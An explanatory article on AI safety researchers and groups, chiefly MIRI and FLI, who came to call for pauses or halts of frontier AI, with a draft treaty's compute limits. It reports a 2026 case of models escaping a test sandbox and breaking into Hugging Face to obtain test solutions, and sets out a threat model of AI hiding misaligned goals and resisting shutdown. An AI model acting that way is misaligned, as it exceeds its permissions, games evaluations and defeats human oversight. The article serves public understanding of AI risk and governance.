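# AI safety researchers and organizations that came to endorse halting frontier AI

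## What a halt, a pause and a slower pace mean

Since 2023, a growing number of people who had worked to build advanced AI or make it safe have publicly called for its development to stop. Some are academics, some work at research nonprofits, and some used to work at the companies that build the most capable systems. Colleagues with similar fears have asked only for a ban that would lift once certain conditions hold, a pause of a few months, or a slower pace. News reports often conflate these demands, though supporters of one may reject another.

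Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of this work. Many of the leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence, which does not exist yet. A common definition is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It comes from the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

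Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and the research on that problem. It is hard because developers train a model instead of writing rules for its behaviour. An automatic process adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well, and developers can interpret only a little of what those numbers do. The score also only approximates what the developers wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case of this, which happened while it was testing the hacking skill of some of its models. According to the company's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, inferred that the company Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke in without being asked to.

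Researchers who fear a loss of control worry about an AI system that is more capable than its makers and has goals slightly different from the ones they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or rewrites it, so a capable enough system would have a reason to hide the mismatch and resist correction. Its makers might not notice in time, and they might not get a second attempt. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied alignment for two decades and now campaigns for an international halt. He said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods and current understanding "would go catastrophically wrong".

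Estimates of the danger are judgements, and they vary widely. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, puts the chance of losing control over a few decades well above 50%, but only if the race continues with no restraint at all. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute disputes the premise, and told CBS that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. TVW reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the takeover risk is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling everyone's information.

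### The strategy before 2023

Few people who took the danger seriously used to ask anyone to stop developing frontier AI. Most did technical research, many of them inside the companies or in close contact with them. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the field, found this odd. In an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried that August, he imagined oil companies and environmental activists as a single "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety already worked that way, with little separation between the people who made models more capable and those who tried to make them safe.

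Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded, turned the arrangement into a company strategy. Lawfare quotes its description of itself as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety had better be at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy the race to superintelligence along with the good practices. Amodei's evidence that rivals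 copy good practices is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he does not estimate how much they also copy the race.

MIRI, which stayed outside the companies, practised a different kind of restraint when it decided in 2018 to keep most new results inside the institute by default. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* traces the decision to concern about advancing capabilities. With this policy, MIRI limited its own publications without asking the companies to do anything.

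Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) set out Alexander's version of the case against calling for a slowdown. Safety advocates had most influence in the United States, so any slowdown they won would fall mainly there and give the lead to developers elsewhere. Criticism would also discourage the friendliest and most careful companies first, leaving the reckless ones in front. Coordination might avoid both results, but it looked very hard. Some alignment researchers also worried that the chips used to train and run models would keep accumulating during a pause, and that capability might jump suddenly when it ended.

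Grace, who worked at the research group AI Impacts, published her essay in December 2022 because she thought the field had dismissed the idea too quickly. She argued that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity should at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building it. She also objected that her colleagues were eager to make enormous efforts to overcome the enormous difficulties of alignment, yet treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to start. Her argument does not answer the worry about reckless rivals, but it does show that many people had ruled out political action without giving it anything like the effort they gave to the technical problem.

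### The two statements of 2023

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought the idea to the public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but did not specify how long it should last.

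Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits when writing the open letter calling for a pause. The other signers saw the text only when FLI asked for their names, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). FLI dates the letter 22 March, and the press had it by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures. Someone had leaked the text before FLI was ready, so the early list included people who had never signed. The number of signatures later passed 31,000.

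FLI's request left existing products and most AI research alone, so it was narrower than its reputation suggests. FLI suggested using a threshold of computation in a training run to decide which projects the pause covered. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted certain experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. The companies were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, while governments set up regulators and began to track large pools of compute. FLI conceded that this work would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would build the political will to continue it.

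The companies did not slow down, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* says the letter had no effect on their pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently, and that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair objection to the letter as a plan for alignment research, but it has less force against the other half of FLI's list, since a government can set up a regulator before anyone has built a dangerous model.

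On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, as well as the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. According to a short preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion. Its value lay in making that concern common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew about it and knew that others did too.

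Within ten weeks, the heads of three companies that FLI had asked to stop training signed a warning about extinction and went on training. Those actions were consistent, because the May sentence ranks a danger and proposes no measure against it. A signer could believe that the best response was more alignment research, regulation, a careful company at the frontier, or a halt. Amodei signed the May sentence and still rejects the March letter. Mowshowitz also signed in May after declining in March, and in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he calls the May text "very obviously not a pause". He now thinks the March letter did harm, because opponents use it to mock anyone who raises the danger, as if all such people had wanted a pause. Bengio signed both, but only his signature on the March letter shows that he wanted a pause in 2023.

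### Five positions

The demands made since then fall into five groups, which differ in what would stop, who would have to agree and what would end the restraint.

| Position | What stops | Who must agree | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitment | Whatever one company chooses to delay or withhold | That company | The company's own decision |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; progress slows to a chosen speed | The leading companies and their governments, and in the fuller versions rival states | No single end; work moves on as developers show that it is safe |
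| Pause | Training above a set level | All leading developers, or governments that compel them | A date or a stated condition |
| Conditional prohibition | Building superintelligence; other AI work continues | Governments, including rivals | Stated conditions, once they are met |
| Halt | Development of more capable frontier AI everywhere | Every country able to build it | No date fixed in advance; a later decision by governments |

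Voluntary commitments are the easiest to obtain. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and in November it delayed training its next frontier model until January (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic didn't need anyone else's consent, but nobody else could hold it to these commitments, and a company that waits alone falls behind rivals that don't.

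Pacing would remove that penalty by slowing everyone together. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on the necessary tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei asked for one that September, but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He favours checkpoints. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says that once a model reached a given level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further. If the developer could never produce that evidence, the checkpoint would amount to a halt for that model. How much pacing differs from a ban therefore depends a good deal on how hard the safety requirements are to meet and who judges the evidence.

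A pause ends on a set date or when a set condition is met. For example, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). It would also outlaw superintelligence permanently, which is stricter than a conditional prohibition because no later finding of safety would lift the ban.

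FLI's 2025 Statement is the standard example of a conditional prohibition. It would bar superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Russell, who signed it, told reporters that it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", according to The Decoder. Readers can take the Statement as leaving current work alone if they think superintelligence is decades away, but not if they expect it from the next few models.

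A halt would go further, stopping the next, stronger models as well as superintelligence. One argument for stopping so early is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which model will be dangerous. Common Dreams reported that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this argument against Amodei's plan to regulate model by model. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, warned that merely slowing down would not avert disaster (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*).

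Amodei considers a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues in his second essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and those who want a halt therefore disagree largely about two factual questions: whether developers can solve alignment while they keep building, and whether an agreement could bind rival states.

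The main changes of position came in this order:

| Date | Who | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | FLI, with Bengio among the signers | Pause of at least six months on training above GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety; Hinton, Bengio and three company heads among the signers | Extinction risk as a global priority, with no measure attached |
| 2024 | MIRI | Puts policy and public campaigning ahead of alignment research |
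| Autumn 2025 | FLI; Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signers | Conditional prohibition of superintelligence |
| July 2026 | More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies | Tools for pacing, to be ready if needed |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, researcher at Anthropic | Resigns and accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Pacing, to begin now |
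| 14 September 2026 | Krueger | A slowdown is not enough |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Pacing by law; still against a pause or a halt |

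## Why MIRI stopped relying on alignment research

For most of its history, MIRI hoped to solve alignment before anyone built superintelligence. On its website, MIRI now says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody has solved the problem. The institute changed its plans several times before reaching that position, and its leaders explained many of the changes in public.

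### Two decades of research plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, initially to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption once he looked into the question properly, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment.

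The turn was probably more gradual than that date suggests. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the organization's first official purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and lists an April 2001 draft called *Creating Friendly AI*. The founders were evidently thinking about friendliness while they still wanted to build AI quickly.

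From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. In 2013 it began a mathematical research programme called agent foundations. Standard theories of decision-making treat the decision-maker as separate from the problem, like a player looking down at a chessboard, but a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It cannot hold a complete model of a world larger than itself, and it might rewrite its own code or build a successor. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that covered these cases because, without one, they did not see how anyone could be confident that a system's goals would survive such changes.

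In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a different programme, which involved much more engineering. It hoped to find ways of building AI whose reasoning people could follow from the start, so that nobody would have to decipher a trained network afterwards. Outsiders can't easily judge how far this got, because MIRI began keeping most of its new results private during these years. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. This doesn't prove that the approach could never work, though they knew more about it than almost anyone else.

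MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It cut back its alignment research, and its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. Its staff argued with other researchers and wrote down why they were worried, most fully in the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI thought most of the field was working on questions that missed the central difficulties or assumed them away. By the end of 2024, MIRI had concluded in a donor update that alignment research across the field, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

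### The two judgements behind the change

Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in October 2023, explained the reasons for the new strategy in the January 2024 update. He had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments might act. A person could accept either judgement and reject the other.

Bourgon (2023) told a US Senate forum in his *Written statement* that alignment was solvable in principle but might take generations of work. MIRI's researchers did not expect to have that long before dangerous systems arrived. In autumn 2023 the institute asked most of them when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The majority said in less than ten years. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52.

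The poll is weak evidence about when AGI will come, because people who think it is far off are less likely to work at MIRI. But it explains why the institute lost confidence in research. If alignment takes two or three generations, even the 52 years that one researcher predicted would not be enough. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI says it would not be surprised to see superintelligence within two to five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away.

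The judgement about governments was newer. MIRI had always thought a worldwide agreement to stop would be extremely hard to get and enforce, so it had preferred to work on alignment, even with little progress. In January 2024, Bourgon still thought an agreement was unlikely, but no longer less likely than a technical solution.

An organization can stay pessimistic throughout and still have good reason to change plans, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it can put its effort into research or into campaigning for a halt, and it estimates the chance of averting disaster with each approach.

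| Year | Invented chance of success through research | Invented chance of success through a halt | Better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 10% | 1% | Research |
| 2022 | 2% | 1% | Research |
| 2024 | 2% | 4% | Halt |

In 2022 the organization has lost most of its hope in research but has no better plan. By 2024 it should switch to pursuing a halt, even though it gives that plan only a 4% chance of success. Its outlook is then slightly better than in 2022 and much worse than in 2017. With these numbers, the plan changes only if the organization both lowers its estimate for research and raises its estimate for a halt. If research still had a 10% chance, a halt at 4% would not be the better plan, and if a halt still had a 1% chance, research would be better even at 2%. Bourgon's own description fits this pattern. He wrote that the situation looked bleak, but a little less so than a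 year before, and that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" while every other plan he knew of seemed worse.

The two plans are connected, which the example leaves out. A halt would give alignment researchers more time, and MIRI had become more pessimistic about its own research partly because it doubted the research could succeed without that time.

### What MIRI saw in 2023

Some of the events MIRI cites made it more worried about how much time was left. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected, and those staff members came to think that developers might need few or no new ideas to build AGI that could destroy the world.

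The other reasons concerned how people reacted. In February 2023 Yudkowsky was interviewed on the podcast Bankless, and in March he published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" in TIME. FLI called for its six-month pause that same month, but Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs under an enforced international agreement. MIRI reports that the article was the most visited page on TIME's site for a week, and that people outside the field responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Hinton and Bengio then issued public warnings, and in May three company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

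Late in the year, Bourgon attended the Senate forum he had written his statement for. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Senators took notes on the answers. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

All this shows that politicians and the public had started to listen. It is much weaker evidence that a government would give up a profitable industry, or trust a rival to do the same. Bourgon's partial answer was that groundwork laid now could be useful later, if a serious accident short of extinction alarmed people enough to act.

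### Objections from staff and readers

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities, and the institute printed her dissent in a footnote to the update. She accepted that policy and communications work could help in the short term. Over a longer period, though, she thought MIRI was best at research, and she wanted it to hire more people for experimental work.

She also thought philosophical arguments aimed at the public were less useful than technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, that would persuade government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the AI companies. Regulators would need to know what to measure and how, and she wanted independent organizations to help work that out so that the companies would not be the only ones who knew. She expected influencing companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for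 substantial regulation within one to three years.

Thiergart's objection is a good one because it does not depend on optimism about AI. Even if a halt is the world's best chance, a group of mathematicians may not be the right people to campaign for it. MIRI should base its plan on how much difference its own staff can make, which depends only partly on the overall chance of a halt. MIRI followed some of her advice by setting up a Technical Governance Team, which studies questions such as how to monitor AI chips, but it put policy and communications first.

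Another objection came in 2024, when MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. A reader of the June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) pointed out that a pause is only useful if people do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would stop supporting research that might fill it. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders had too little hope in the agent foundations programme.

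According to the January 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky think that humans at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They would first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. In support of this route, Bourgon argues that regulators might struggle to tell when AI research had become safe to resume, whereas success at enhancing human minds would be easier to recognize. Not everyone at MIRI is as pessimistic about ordinary research. A halt that lasted until enhanced humans had solved alignment would be much longer than most supporters of a pause have in mind. MIRI does want the halt to end eventually, and says that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy.

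### Why MIRI would not ask for less

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its goal was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believed nothing less would prevent the destruction of humanity. Its communications manager, who wrote the document, rejected advice from several well-wishers that the institute should be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save its credibility for when it counted.

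One of her reasons was that she expected legislative compromise to weaken any bill on extinction until it no longer worked. She thought legislators would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they believed that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children, and that a softer message could not convince them of this. Plenty of other organizations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and she wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences had grown tired of political talk and could tell when someone was trying to manage their reactions.

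The strategy does include one smaller request, the off switch. MIRI asks governments and companies to prepare the rules, compute controls and procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decide to. MIRI's *Take Action*, a page for the general public, says the international community should do this immediately. Bourgon had already proposed parts of it to the Senate, including a registry of advanced AI chips and research into how to check what a data centre is doing. A government could agree to all of this without accepting that extinction is likely. MIRI can ask for it without weakening its main message, because an off switch leaves a full halt possible and doesn't replace it.

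MIRI planned to reach voters, policymakers and their staff, and the advisers policymakers rely on, especially those with a background in national security. It did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognized AI experts and did not think it had to. It left protests and demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour to other groups. It also hoped to find a spokesperson besides Yudkowsky, who had little time or energy to spare. The communications manager acknowledged that the institute might lose some invitations by being blunt.

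MIRI's refusal to compromise makes more sense the more certain the danger is. If superintelligence built with current methods is almost sure to kill everyone, a law that delays it by a year or makes it slightly safer achieves very little, and MIRI is right to refuse. But if the risk is smaller and depends on how careful developers are, a compromise that removes a quarter of it would be worth having. One reader who replied to the strategy thought several people at MIRI put the chance of extinction this century above 80% without a global pause. He put it below 20%, a figure at which the case against compromise is much weaker.

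### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025, that if anybody builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

They start from the claim that machines can become far more capable than people, because human intelligence is not a natural limit and computers think faster and can be copied. Bourgon made the same point to the Senate using the example of chess, where programs reached a human level and soon permanently surpassed human players. He expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and strategy.

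MIRI also points out that these systems are "grown, not crafted", meaning that developers train them instead of writing their rules. When such a system behaves badly, an engineer has no faulty line of code to find and correct.

Training rewards success at difficult tasks, and a system that keeps looking for ways around obstacles succeeds more often than one that gives up. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect highly trained systems to act as if they want things, whether or not they have anything like feelings.

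The authors then argue that an AI system will end up wanting something other than what its makers intended. Their main analogy is with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes. Our ancestors developed a taste for sweet things because sugar provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy, and they enjoy them anyway. Nobody who knew only what evolution selected for would have predicted this. Similarly, training could give an AI preferences that fit its makers' wishes during training but diverge from them once the AI has more options.

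A superintelligence with strange preferences could have reason to kill people without hating them. Very few of the things it might want would be best served by keeping billions of people alive and free. People would be using resources that it could put to other purposes, and they might try to switch it off or build a competitor. Bourgon compared this to the many species that humans have wiped out without hostility, while pursuing other goals. MIRI expects humanity to lose a conflict with such a system for the same reason that an amateur loses to a chess program. The amateur can be fairly sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him.

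The last part of MIRI's argument is that developers can practise their alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over. Sooner or later they will have to rely on those methods with a system that is strong enough. Engineers who lose a space probe to a fault they never saw on the ground can launch another one, but if alignment methods fail on such a system, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Since the danger would be the same whichever company or country went first, MIRI concludes that development has to stop everywhere.

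The claim that developers don't understand their own systems is the least controversial part of this argument. The argument depends much more on the step from imperfect goals to lethal ones, which readers had already attacked in 2024 in their replies to MIRI's communications strategy. The reader who put the risk below 20% complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made few predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Another said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program a self-improving AI by hand and had dismissed neural networks, which turned out to be the method that worked. This reader added that today's language models mostly do what people ask.

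MIRI's defenders replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than next month's weather. But one critic pointed out that a forecast for 2100 usually comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, so a good theory of AI catastrophe should predict something about the years before it. This is a strong reason to doubt the word "everyone" in the title, or at least the certainty behind it, but the testing problem would remain even if the risk were 20%.

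The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of intermediate evidence the critics wanted. OpenAI's models pursued a good test result in a way nobody had asked for, which fits the book's account of what training for success does. The book's conclusion also depends on models having lasting goals of their own, and the break-in doesn't show that these models did.

Soares gives a less extreme figure when predicting the actual future. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 50%. This is consistent with the book, which predicts what will happen if someone builds superintelligence with current methods, because his estimate also has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds it in that time or that governments step in. According to Mint, Soares wants to stop training general-purpose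 systems but let narrower work continue, such as work on cancer or self-driving cars. MIRI's website goes further and calls for stopping AI development "altogether".

### Campaigning in 2025 and 2026

The book gave MIRI a much larger audience. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) said interviews with the book's authors had drawn millions of views and several members of Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking. It also admitted that it was too early to be confident about the book's effect and that political interest had not yet led to action. By then MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and expected to spend around $7.1 million over the year. Its governance team had drafted an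 international agreement to accompany the campaign.

Staff also made the argument to officials. Scher spoke to a scientific advisory board of the United Nations about how to verify what countries do with AI. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons about the race to build superintelligence, as Stewart (2025) reported in *MIRI Newsletter 124*.

In 2026 MIRI broadened its approach by starting AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. It hoped that readers who came for ordinary news would listen to the larger argument. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* also lists an opinion piece in The Hill that urged the US government to lead a global halt, and six new papers from the institute's governance team.

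That June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. This is close to the reasoning behind the off switch, though MIRI wants to stop Anthropic from developing its next models. MIRI responded by asking its supporters to contact their political representatives and call for an international halt.

After the September resignations, MIRI wrote in a post called "Meeting the moment" that the global conversation on AI had begun. It connected this with Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, calls from chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. In a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf, Scher said that MIRI had been warning of extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had only recently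 become aware of the danger. The figure of two decades is about right if counted from MIRI's turn to alignment around 2003.

Bourgon's judgement about governments still looked doubtful more than two years after he published it, when Senator Bernie Sanders told an online forum on 30 April 2026 that the US Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the existential threat. But on 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, with support from several parties, according to Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, a separate nonprofit that lobbies for such a ban. Sanders and Casar announced their own bill in the United States the same month. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari says Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence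 without waiting for 2027.

Introducing a bill is far easier than passing one. MIRI can also claim only part of the credit for these bills. Miotti attributes the new attention to Coxon's warning and to the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents, the kind of accident Bourgon had thought might change minds. Not all the politicians have taken up MIRI's demand, either. Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence, and ControlAI's draft for Congress would expressly let other AI development continue, while MIRI also wants to stop the next general-purpose models.

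## What a halt would stop and how it would be enforced

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has worked out in some detail how governments could stop the next general-purpose models. In May 2025, two of its members compared the ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and in November the team published a draft of the agreement it wants governments to sign.

### Four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the name "Light-Touch" for a world much like today's, where companies develop AI with little government interference. They don't expect it to last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their armies and economies. They expect that in the meantime developers will openly release very capable models, which would help anyone trying to make biological weapons. They doubt that defensive technology would keep up, even with the heavy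 investment some people propose, because such weapons look much easier to build than to defend against.

In a "US National Project", the US government would race to build advanced AI and use it to control AI development everywhere. The government could guard the project's models closely. But it would also have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, solve alignment quickly, and prevent anyone from using the AI to seize power in the US.

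"Threat of Sabotage" is a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. It works only while each government can monitor and sabotage its rivals' projects. The leading projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments.

Barnett and Scher favour "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop frontier AI development and later use them. The halt would last until the field had "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

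The paper rates each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe. One of them, bad lock-in, means the world gets stuck in a harmful condition, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
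| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, so they reject any plan under which somebody is likely to build it before alignment is solved. Sabotage might delay that, but they are not sure a standoff based on threats of sabotage would stay stable, and an actual attack could start a war.

The ratings are judgements that depend heavily on MIRI's pessimism about alignment. Someone who expected a careful national project to solve alignment would rate that project's risk of losing control much lower. The low ratings for a halt also seem to apply to one that governments have already managed to set up and maintain. The paper lists "difficult to implement" separately as a drawback, along with slower benefits from AI and the admission that a halt is "not a complete strategy".

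The off switch makes the first step easier, since governments could build it without deciding to use it. They would need to know where the important chips are and what they are being used for, and they would need the authority to order a stop and a plan for emergencies. Barnett and Scher add that these powers would help governments deal with terrorists or a destabilizing arms race. In May 2025, though, much of the design was still unresolved. The paper lists about 400 open research questions across the four scenarios, including which chips governments would have to monitor once a halt began.

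### The draft agreement

The team answers some of those questions with the full text of a treaty in a later paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They call their numbers best guesses and admit that the political will to sign such a treaty does not exist.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips and reviewing research, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions. The goal is for every other country to join. As an incentive, only members could own or operate AI chips above a small scale, and members would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside. Taiwan, where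 most AI chips come from, could accept inspections without formally signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
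| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, including any that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run under those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Any training run | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

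An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit. A cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips in separate places count as one cluster if they work together on a task or the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than connections outside data centres.

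Suppose a company wants to train a new language model on 1,000 H100s. Under the paper's efficiency assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cluster performs about 10¹⁸. The cluster has more than 16 chips, so it must be in a declared facility. A ten-day run lasts 864,000 seconds and uses about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the limit for new models. The company could go ahead if it reported the run beforehand, gave officials supervised access to its code and data, and used only training methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

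If the company kept going, it would cross 10²⁴ FLOP midway through the twelfth day and break the agreement. If it were improving an existing model instead of training a new one, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP, and it would have to stop early on the second day.

Companies already exceed these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The agreement would prohibit training a new model on that scale, but people could keep using DeepSeek-V3. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and could let some of those projects exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

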